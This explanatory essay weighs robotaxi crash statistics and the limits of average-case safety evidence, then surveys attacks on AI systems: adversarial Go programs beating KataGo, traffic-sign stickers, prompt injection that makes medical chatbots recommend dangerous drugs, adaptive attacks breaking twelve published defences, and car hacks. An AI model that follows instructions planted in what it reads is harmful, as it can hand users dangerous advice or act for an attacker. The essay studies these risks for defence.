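Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault but excludes those in which nothing touched its car, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles. The comparison would therefore omit a robotaxi that made two other cars swerve into each other, or one that blocked an ambulance. This exclusion is reasonable for comparing drivers, but it means an attacker could cause some kinds of harm without affecting the published crash rate.

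### Insurance claims

A second study, by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, uses insurance claims, which do not depend on whether anyone called the police. It covers 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The UK government cites these figures and the 56.7-million-mile results in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles.

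An earlier study by the same group covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. The larger sample included injury claims, so the "complete elimination" in the first study was partly due to its smaller sample.

### An independent check

Waymo took part in both of those studies. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*, using federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, about 50 million miles in this period.

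The federal reports include incidents that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents, and then dropped those that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or did not involve the automation. They read the written accounts of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

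Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, but that difference was not statistically significant. The study showed no reduction for cyclists, but that result is based on only three crashes.

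The benefit varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but the sample was small.

Reading crash reports is subjective, but the researchers' method has different weaknesses from Waymo's, so the fact that both found a large reduction is good evidence. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) adds some support by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, and it covers every company that files reports. Its results fit Waymo's finding of especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the mix of crash types cannot show how often a fleet crashes.

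This leaves the other companies' safety records largely unknown. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had 41 police-reportable crashes in its driverless service, which it stopped in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Without its mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether 41 was high. Waymo's results are therefore evidence that an automated system can be much safer than human drivers, but they do not show that automated systems in general are.

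### Disputes over the human benchmark

Koopman and Widen argue that a fair human baseline is hard to build. Their example compares a new automated car on empty city streets in good weather with an average driver in a 12-year-old car with outdated safety features, who also drives in snow, on dangerous secondary roads and sometimes drunk. Any of these differences can matter a lot. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest.

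Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this objection by excluding freeways and matching locations, but it does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Quartz (2026) noted a wider limit, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. They had no mileage by speed limit, so they could not tell how much of the safety difference comes from slower roads.

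The choice of area can matter even more. These are the two human benchmarks for injury crashes per million miles:

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes is large enough to explain the gap between its benchmark and IIHS's. In San Francisco the benchmarks differ by a factor of five, probably because IIHS used the whole urbanised area while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts its cars serve. The two benchmarks also cover different periods.

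Waymo's injury-crash rate of 0.67 per million miles is 55% below the lower IIHS benchmark of 1.49 for all areas combined. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo because it counts every injury that Waymo reported but only the human crashes that reached police records. The size of the benefit is open to dispute, but only a much larger error in the benchmark would remove it.

Koopman and Widen's objection about vehicle age leads to what they call a "risk subsidy". If automatic emergency braking makes a car much safer and an automated driver makes it somewhat less safe, the car might still be safer than an older fleet without emergency braking, but people would be safer driving the new car themselves. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis in which early adopters of one driver-assistance feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than with it off.

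The Swiss Re study tested this by adding a benchmark of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than these cars, compared with 88% and 92% fewer against the original benchmark. The figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so newer equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Drivers of newer cars may also differ from other drivers, but if they are more careful, this benchmark is harder to beat.

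Empty cars are another source of bias. A robotaxi driving to a pickup has nobody inside to injure, and Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos in their sample were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with people on board. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars may exaggerate the drop in injuries somewhat, but they cannot explain the drop in airbag deployments.

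Critics also ask whether an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is the right standard. Waymo answers that nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk, so a crash rate for sober drivers is hard to calculate. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but add that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a fleet "safe". The average is the relevant baseline for the net-safety argument if robotaxis replace typical traffic, but it may not be if they mostly replace professional drivers or bus journeys.

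Robotaxis could also add traffic. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but this understates the increase needed. With a crash rate 82% lower than human drivers', its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more miles to measure. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is r per mile and deaths happen independently. The chance of seeing none in n miles is:

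P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, an analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Koopman and Widen put the human rate at one death per 74 million miles, so a fleet needs 3 × 74 million, or 222 million, death-free miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

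The answer changes with the benchmark:

| Human benchmark | Miles per event | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths, Koopman and Widen's figure | 74 million | 222 million |
| US deaths, 2025 rate | 91 million | 273 million |
| UK deaths | 192 million | 576 million |
| Involvement in fatal crashes, IIHS study areas, no freeways | 45 million | 136 million |

The last row counts vehicles in fatal crashes, while the others count deaths. It is calculated from the IIHS data, in which 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles.

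Any deaths in the period would have raised the number of miles the fleet needed to pass the same test. At the human rate of one death per 74 million miles, one death raises the requirement from 222 million miles to about 351 million, and two raise it to about 466 million. Even a fleet that was truly five times as safe as human drivers would have only a 55% chance of completing 222 million miles without a death.

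In 2016, *Driving to safety*, whose abstract Schneier reproduced, calculated that test fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive these distances. By the spring of 2026 Waymo had driven more than 222 million miles, but its mileage alone does not pass the test, because it has not published a separate count of deaths or stated that there were none. Any fatal crashes for which it had obtained police reports would be among the three serious crashes in its latest results. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

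Teoh and colleagues found no report of a fatal crash involving any company's highly automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024. This is weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the human rate in the same areas, about 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over Waymo's 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

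The other evidence on deaths comes from simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the system would prevent many deaths, but they depend on how realistic the simulation is and don't cover new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

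### What a software update does to the record

The rule of three assumes that all the miles come from the same system. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many software releases, and Koopman and Widen call it problematic to add up miles across upgrades. On a strict view, the mileage count restarts at zero with each new release.

That would make statistical proof impossible in practice. Waymo's fleet now covers about 50 million miles a quarter. If, for example, the company released new driving software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even if no one died over that distance, the most that could be concluded is that the version was no more than about 13 times as dangerous as a human driver.

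Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, as in studies of emergency braking across several manufacturers. The company uses separate safety checks to approve each release. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the programme's overall effect so far, but someone deciding whether to trust the next version needs a reason to think it resembles the earlier ones.

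Bayesian statistics can make that reason part of the calculation. An assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and revises it as the miles accumulate. However, a prior chosen for convenience can be more optimistic than the evidence justifies. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

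A simple version shows how this works. Let p be the human death rate, and let θ be the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the fleet's rate is no higher than some lower figure ε. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n death-free miles, the confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers is at least:

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

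If p is one death per 74 million miles, ε is a tenth of that, and θ is 90%, confidence reaches 95% after about 61 million death-free miles, far fewer than 222 million. If θ is only 50%, it takes about 242 million. Prior knowledge therefore saves a lot of driving only when it is strong, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) also conclude in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. That strength has to come from the car's design and earlier verification, not from the mathematics.

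The same approach can carry evidence across an update. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work that uses safe operation before a change as evidence of safety after it, assuming the change is an improvement. A second line of work adds prior confidence that the software has no faults. A third, "confidence bootstrapping", starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation justifies predictions about the next stretch of driving.

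Small doubts about updates add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in the current version and 99% confident that each update will make it no worse, then without new evidence, the assessor's guaranteed confidence falls to 83% after twelve updates.

Salako and Muhammad also found that when records lack detail, an assumption that looks conservative can lead to a dangerously optimistic conclusion. They consider a monitor in the car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and that can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous. If the log shows only that the monitor failed, the assessor has to assume which kind of failure occurred.

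### Applying the same arithmetic to attacks

Even 271.3 million miles without a fleet-wide attack would be too few to show that attacks are rare enough to preserve the safety benefit in the break-even example. The rule of three would put the attack rate below one per 90 million miles, which allows up to about two attacks a year at Waymo's current pace of about 200 million miles a year. In the example, one attack every seven years that reached 1% of the fleet was enough to cancel the benefit.

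More driving would lower the calculated limit even if Waymo's security were unchanged, because the rule assumes that the next mile carries the same risk as the past ones. That assumption is roughly true of pedestrians stepping into the road but not of attackers.

Conservative Bayesian methods still assume that the mix of situations stays the same. Salako and Muhammad's model, for example, treats each observation as coming from "a stable operational profile". An attacker changes that mix. An assessor could include a cautious prior belief about security, but miles driven without incident would be a poor reason to become more confident that the system is secure.

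Resistance to attack is better measured per serious attempt than per mile. If ten skilled teams tried to take control of a fleet and all failed, the same reasoning would put the success rate of similar attempts below about 26%, with 95% confidence. That is much weaker than what Waymo can claim about injuries, and it would not cover an eleventh team that had learned from the first ten. Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in ordinary traffic on the city streets where they operate. More miles will make that estimate more precise, but the record contains almost no evidence about attacks that nobody has seriously tried.

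## Attack experiments on systems that perform well on average

Experiments can test systems against the serious attacks that a crash record lacks. Researchers take a system that does well in ordinary use, try to make it fail, and count how often they succeed. If good average performance made systems resistant to attack, those with the best averages should be hard to make fail.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

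The board game Go is the cleanest test because the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player, and every game has a clear result. Strong Go programs have also had a lot of practice against opponents trying to beat them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, was far better than any human player.

KataGo, a Go program, learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program purely to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. The researchers did not use the internal weights of KataGo's neural network, but they could feed it any position and see the output, which anyone who can run a copy of a program can also do.

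The researchers' first adversary exploited a flaw in how KataGo ended games. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers blocked the flaw with a simple rule, the adversary lost 1,000 out of 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the repaired version, and it exploited a weakness that was much harder to fix. This adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

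| Positions KataGo examined before each move | Games played | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None (no look-ahead) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the repaired version and the last two for the original. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Examining more positions helped, but KataGo still lost most games even at 10 million.

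The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who would rank below KataGo by ordinary results. KataGo's excellent average came from games against opponents who were trying to play good Go, so it doesn't measure how KataGo performs against an opponent who plays differently.

One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several leading programs from different teams. The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The programs shared a weakness, but an attacker had to adjust to each program to exploit it reliably.

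Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo heavily since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody in those three years had exploited the weaknesses that let the attack win almost every game.

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new version. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

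Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first of the other two had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type might judge groups of stones by local patterns, which would fail on large rings.

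| Defence | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions | None | 91% at 512 positions per move; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Usually under 5% at 256 positions per move | 81% at 512; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 | 78% at 65,536 |

Cells with two figures show results from two different attackers. The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new trick that did not involve the ring. Most of the others used variations on the ring that look similar to a human player. Novices can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation, but the defended programs did not generalise from one variation to another.

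The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help it. Blocking a known attack also took relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender against them. Even so, the attacker that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

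These results show that superhuman average performance does not guarantee resistance to attack, since a system can outperform people on average and still fail in a situation that a beginner could handle. They do not show how common such weaknesses are in other systems, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

A Go attacker can practise on a copy of the program as often as the computing budget allows, but someone who wants to fool a car's camera usually cannot inspect the carmaker's software and has to put something printed on the road. Several research teams have made stickers and posters that cause a neural network to miss a real traffic sign or detect a false one. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Its altered speed-limit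 signs, made without access to the software, consistently fooled the system in real driving conditions.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They rebuilt the three published sign-hiding attacks that seemed most likely to work on unfamiliar systems, and made two versions of each using different public image-recognition models. They tried all six versions on four car models from 2023 and 2024. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits and one could read both, which made five functions to attack and 30 combinations of attack and function. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, in bright sun on the roof of a parking structure.

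In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car read the sign correctly every time. In the other two, which involved the same car, the attack hid a stop sign on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported against unfamiliar systems. One of the three attacks had fooled a commercial car in its creators' own test but failed in all ten of its combinations here.

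The researchers think a memory feature explains part of the gap. In three of the four cars, once the camera had recognised a sign, the software remembered it until the car passed the sign's location, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from these cars must therefore work at every moment when the camera could recognise it, while an attack that makes a false sign register has to work only once.

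Suppose the camera has ten independent chances to read a sign, and the system remembers a sign once it has detected it. A sticker that defeats 90% of readings would hide the sign on only 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). A false sign that fools the camera on 10% of readings would register on 65% of approaches. When the researchers rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for this memory, some success rates fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even though the attackers had full access to the model.

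Memory can't fully explain the results, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled had it.

The 28 failures are good evidence that someone who copies a published attack and tries it on an unfamiliar car will probably fail. They are weaker evidence about an adaptive attacker, because the experiment reused existing attacks and did not redesign them for each car. Such an attacker could rent the vulnerable model, try all six stickers and keep one that works. The 6.7% average describes a random attack on a random car, but an attacker who can test first can choose both. The experiment also ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in 16.

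Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands.

Other things would have to go wrong before a hidden stop sign caused a crash. The researchers measured what appeared on the car's display, and a human driver would still have seen the sign through the windscreen. A driverless car on roads its operator has mapped could check the map for the sign. Vandals can also remove a stop sign, which would mislead human drivers too.

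### Planted instructions in medical advice

Attackers can practise more easily on language models, since anyone can open an account. Language models also have trouble telling a user's instructions apart from instructions that someone else has planted in the text they read. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, tested prompt injection attacks on commercial models in a controlled simulation. According to Scimex's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts*, the attacks produced bad advice in 94.4% of cases with moderate or high potential for harm, such as combining drugs that are risky together. The rate was 91.7% for cases with extremely high potential for harm, including recommending thalidomide, which can cause severe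 birth defects, to pregnant women. The similar rates suggest that the models' safeguards were not much stricter where the stakes were higher.

*Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* reports that both flagship and lightweight models were vulnerable, and that the bad advice often continued into later turns of the conversation. Choosing a more capable model was therefore not enough protection. A hospital that tested these models only on ordinary medical questions would not have discovered the problem.

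No patient received this advice, and a pharmacist or doctor might have stopped much of it. People who manipulate their own chatbot mostly endanger themselves. The greater danger comes from someone who can change what other people's chatbots read. The study's success rates don't measure how often that would happen, because they apply only once the planted instructions have reached the model.

### Published defences against adaptive attackers

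Developers have proposed many defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. Most looked excellent in their first tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

The original tests had mostly used a fixed list of known attacks, or automated attacks not tailored to the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues used programs that repeatedly proposed an attack, observed the result and revised the attack. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. They gave the automated attackers plenty of computing power, and in the tests of filters the attackers could also see how confident the filter was that it had detected an attack.

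| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that screen what goes in or comes out | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
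| Hidden checks that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A company relying on those figures would have thought it had almost solved the problem. Secrecy gave MELON some protection, since attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when they knew its full design.

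Resistance to existing attacks is therefore also an average, measured over a set of cases that somebody collected earlier, and attackers don't have to choose from that set. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust. At best, it can show that a determined attempt to break the defence failed. The sign experiment also used existing attacks, so by this standard it is reassuring mainly about unsophisticated attackers.

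The re-test showed whether attackers could break each defence, but not how much time or money they would need. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking opportunistic attacks. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% does not prove it is the best of the twelve. The experiment also had no human comparison group. Office workers follow instructions in forged emails too, so an AI assistant that attackers can fool might still be no worse than the person it replaces.

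### Why the number of tries matters

On selected scenarios in the same experiment, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Many people worked on each scenario, and the group succeeded if any one of them found a working attack.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability s and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

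P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (s = 1%), the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

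Cutting the success rate of a single attempt to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps if each attempt takes a day and risks arrest, as with tampering on a public road, but it helps much less if a program can make a thousand attempts overnight.

Real attempts are rarely independent, partly because some targets are easy and others may be unbreakable. Suppose that no attack works on half of all targets, and that each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds falls from 63% to 43%. The formula could also give too low an answer, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

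### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

Developers now publish some of these rates in system cards, the reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards allow a comparison over about eight months. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the earliest figures, which come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat covered the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, and *Section 8* summarises the April card for Mythos Preview.

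| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), controlling a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 0.1% | 4.8% after 100, or 6.1% with extended reasoning | About 10% |

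The tests differ, so the rows don't form a strict ranking. In all three, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others. The single-attempt rate was still a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. For Opus 4.5, that rate was 4.7%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts was 63%.

Opus 4.5 nevertheless did better than its rivals. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, also leading models at the time, succeeded up to 92% of the time. Models with broadly similar general abilities therefore differed considerably in how well they resisted attack.

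Results also varied within a single model. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it controlled a computer screen, a series of 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time even with added safeguards. An average over the two settings would describe neither, and an attacker would target screen control whenever a user had it switched on.

Defenses have improved quickly since then. In tests of web browsing, attacks succeeded in 80.41% of the environments against Opus 4.6 and in one of 148 against Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports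 a further improvement in September.

These figures are the best evidence against the pessimistic reading of the 2025 experiments, since they show that a developer can greatly reduce a weakness within months. The models became more capable over the same period, so the figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from general ability and how much from work on this particular problem. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and that bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

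Even a low attack success rate can matter when a model has many copies. An attacker who puts an instruction on a popular web page gets one attempt at every AI agent that reads it. If a million agents read the page and the success rate is 0.1%, the attacker would take over 1,000 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The harm would depend on what those agents could do, such as send emails or make payments, so a risk estimate needs the number of attempts and the damage from each success as well as the success rate.

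Attackers can do much of their practice in private. A Go player can train against a downloaded copy of KataGo, and someone planning to tamper with a road sign can use a rented car to test stickers. Developers of language models can watch for and close accounts that make many failed attacks, but they can't see practice on a copy running on the attacker's own computer.

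## Incidents and models of fleet-wide attack

Outside the laboratory, researchers have hacked production cars, and attackers have disrupted fleets and tampered with an industrial safety system. Whole fleets of robotaxis have also stopped by accident. No known hack of road vehicles has killed large numbers of people, but researchers have repeatedly found flaws that exposed very large numbers of cars to attack at once.

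### Demonstrations on production cars

In July 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from about ten miles away while Andy Greenberg, a journalist at *Wired*, drove it at 70 mph on a highway in St. Louis. They switched on the wipers and changed the radio and air conditioning, then cut the transmission so that the accelerator no longer worked. Later, in a parking lot, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

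Miller and Valasek got in through the mobile connection of the car's entertainment system and estimated that about 471,000 vehicles on the road had the same weakness. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2016 the pair turned the steering wheel at speed, but only with a laptop plugged into the car. They had shown that a stranger could interfere with driving from a distance, but not that anyone could do it to thousands of moving cars at once.

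Later demonstrations exposed far more cars but gave researchers control of fewer functions. In June 2024, the security researcher Sam Curry and three colleagues found flaws in a Kia web portal that let them send commands to most Kias built after 2013, starting from a licence plate number. In about 30 seconds they could locate a car, unlock it, sound its horn and start its engine. They could not steer or brake it, and the immobiliser would still have kept a thief from driving it away. Five months later, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a Subaru portal meant for employees. There they could send similar commands to connected Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see a year of each car's past locations. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day, and the researchers published it in January 2025.

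Researchers were still finding such flaws in 2026. Paganini's *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars* (2026) described a remote hack that reached one model's lights, audio and cabin surveillance. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* covered a flaw, since patched, that let hackers unlock the cars and start their engines. tportal's *Stručnjaci uspjeli daljinski otključati i pokrenuti automobile dvaju velikih proizvođača* (2026) appears to describe the same flaw and adds that an attacker in another country could locate a car.

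| Demonstration | Cars exposed | Functions reached | Steering or brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep, 2015 | About 471,000 | Transmission, wipers, radio | Brakes at low speed, steering in reverse |
| Kia, 2024 | Most built after 2013 | Location, locks, horn, engine start | No |
| Subaru, published 2025 | Connected cars in three countries | Location, locks, engine start | No |
| BYD Shark 6, 2026 | One model | Lights, audio, cabin surveillance | None reported |
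| Two large carmakers, 2026 | All their internet-connected cars | Location, locks, engine start | None reported |

In the break-even formula, the portal flaws had a very large f (the share of the fleet that an attack compromises) and a k (deaths per compromised car) close to zero. They could still have seriously harmed particular people. A stalker could use a year of someone's location history, and crash rates don't measure that kind of harm.

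The number of exposed cars is a poor measure of danger without knowing which functions are exposed and from what range. Cawley (2026), in *Experts warn 2.2 million cars could be at risk of hijacking*, reported a weakness in Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Attacking all 2.2 million cars at once would be hard if the attacker had to be near each one, but might be possible through a web portal.

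### Malicious attacks

An early attack on many cars at once took place in Austin, Texas, in 2010. A man who had lost his job at a car dealership got into the system the dealership used to pressure customers who missed payments. More than 100 customers found that their cars would not start or their horns would not stop honking. The system had no command for stopping a moving car, so the attack stranded people but did not cause crashes.

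On September 1, 2022, someone used false orders to send dozens of Yandex taxis to the same address on Kutuzovsky Prospekt in Moscow. Yandex said that drivers spent about 40 minutes in the resulting jam. Accounts linked to the hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility. The cars had human drivers, who followed the app just as the fifty Waymos in San Francisco did three years later, though the taxi drivers could at least see the jam and decide to leave. A shared dispatch system can therefore produce a common-cause failure without automated driving, and a fair comparison has to count this risk on the human side too.

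Most attacks on robotaxis have been physical. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A crowd in the city's Chinatown burned a Waymo in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several in June 2025. These attacks need people beside each car, which limits how many cars they can affect. But they show that some people are willing to break the law to harm robotaxis.

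The 2017 Triton attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia is the clearest case of someone attacking a safety system itself. The attackers put malicious software on the controllers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. Some controllers detected a fault and stopped the plant, which led investigators to the software. FireEye, a security company that worked on the case, thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by mistake while preparing to do physical damage. In 2022 US prosecutors published charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute.

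Nobody was hurt at the plant, and an accident record would list only an unplanned shutdown. But the attackers had spent months getting access to equipment whose only purpose was to prevent disasters. This case is evidence against the claim that nobody would bother to attack a safety system.

### Fleets that stopped by accident

Accidental stoppages give better data on how far one failure can spread, because companies and cities have had to account for them. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the state's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops for ordinary reasons such as congestion. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

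Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. This worked for the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed the usual number, and cars waited at junctions for an answer. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that the mayor texted Waymo at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service nine minutes later and resumed it the next day.

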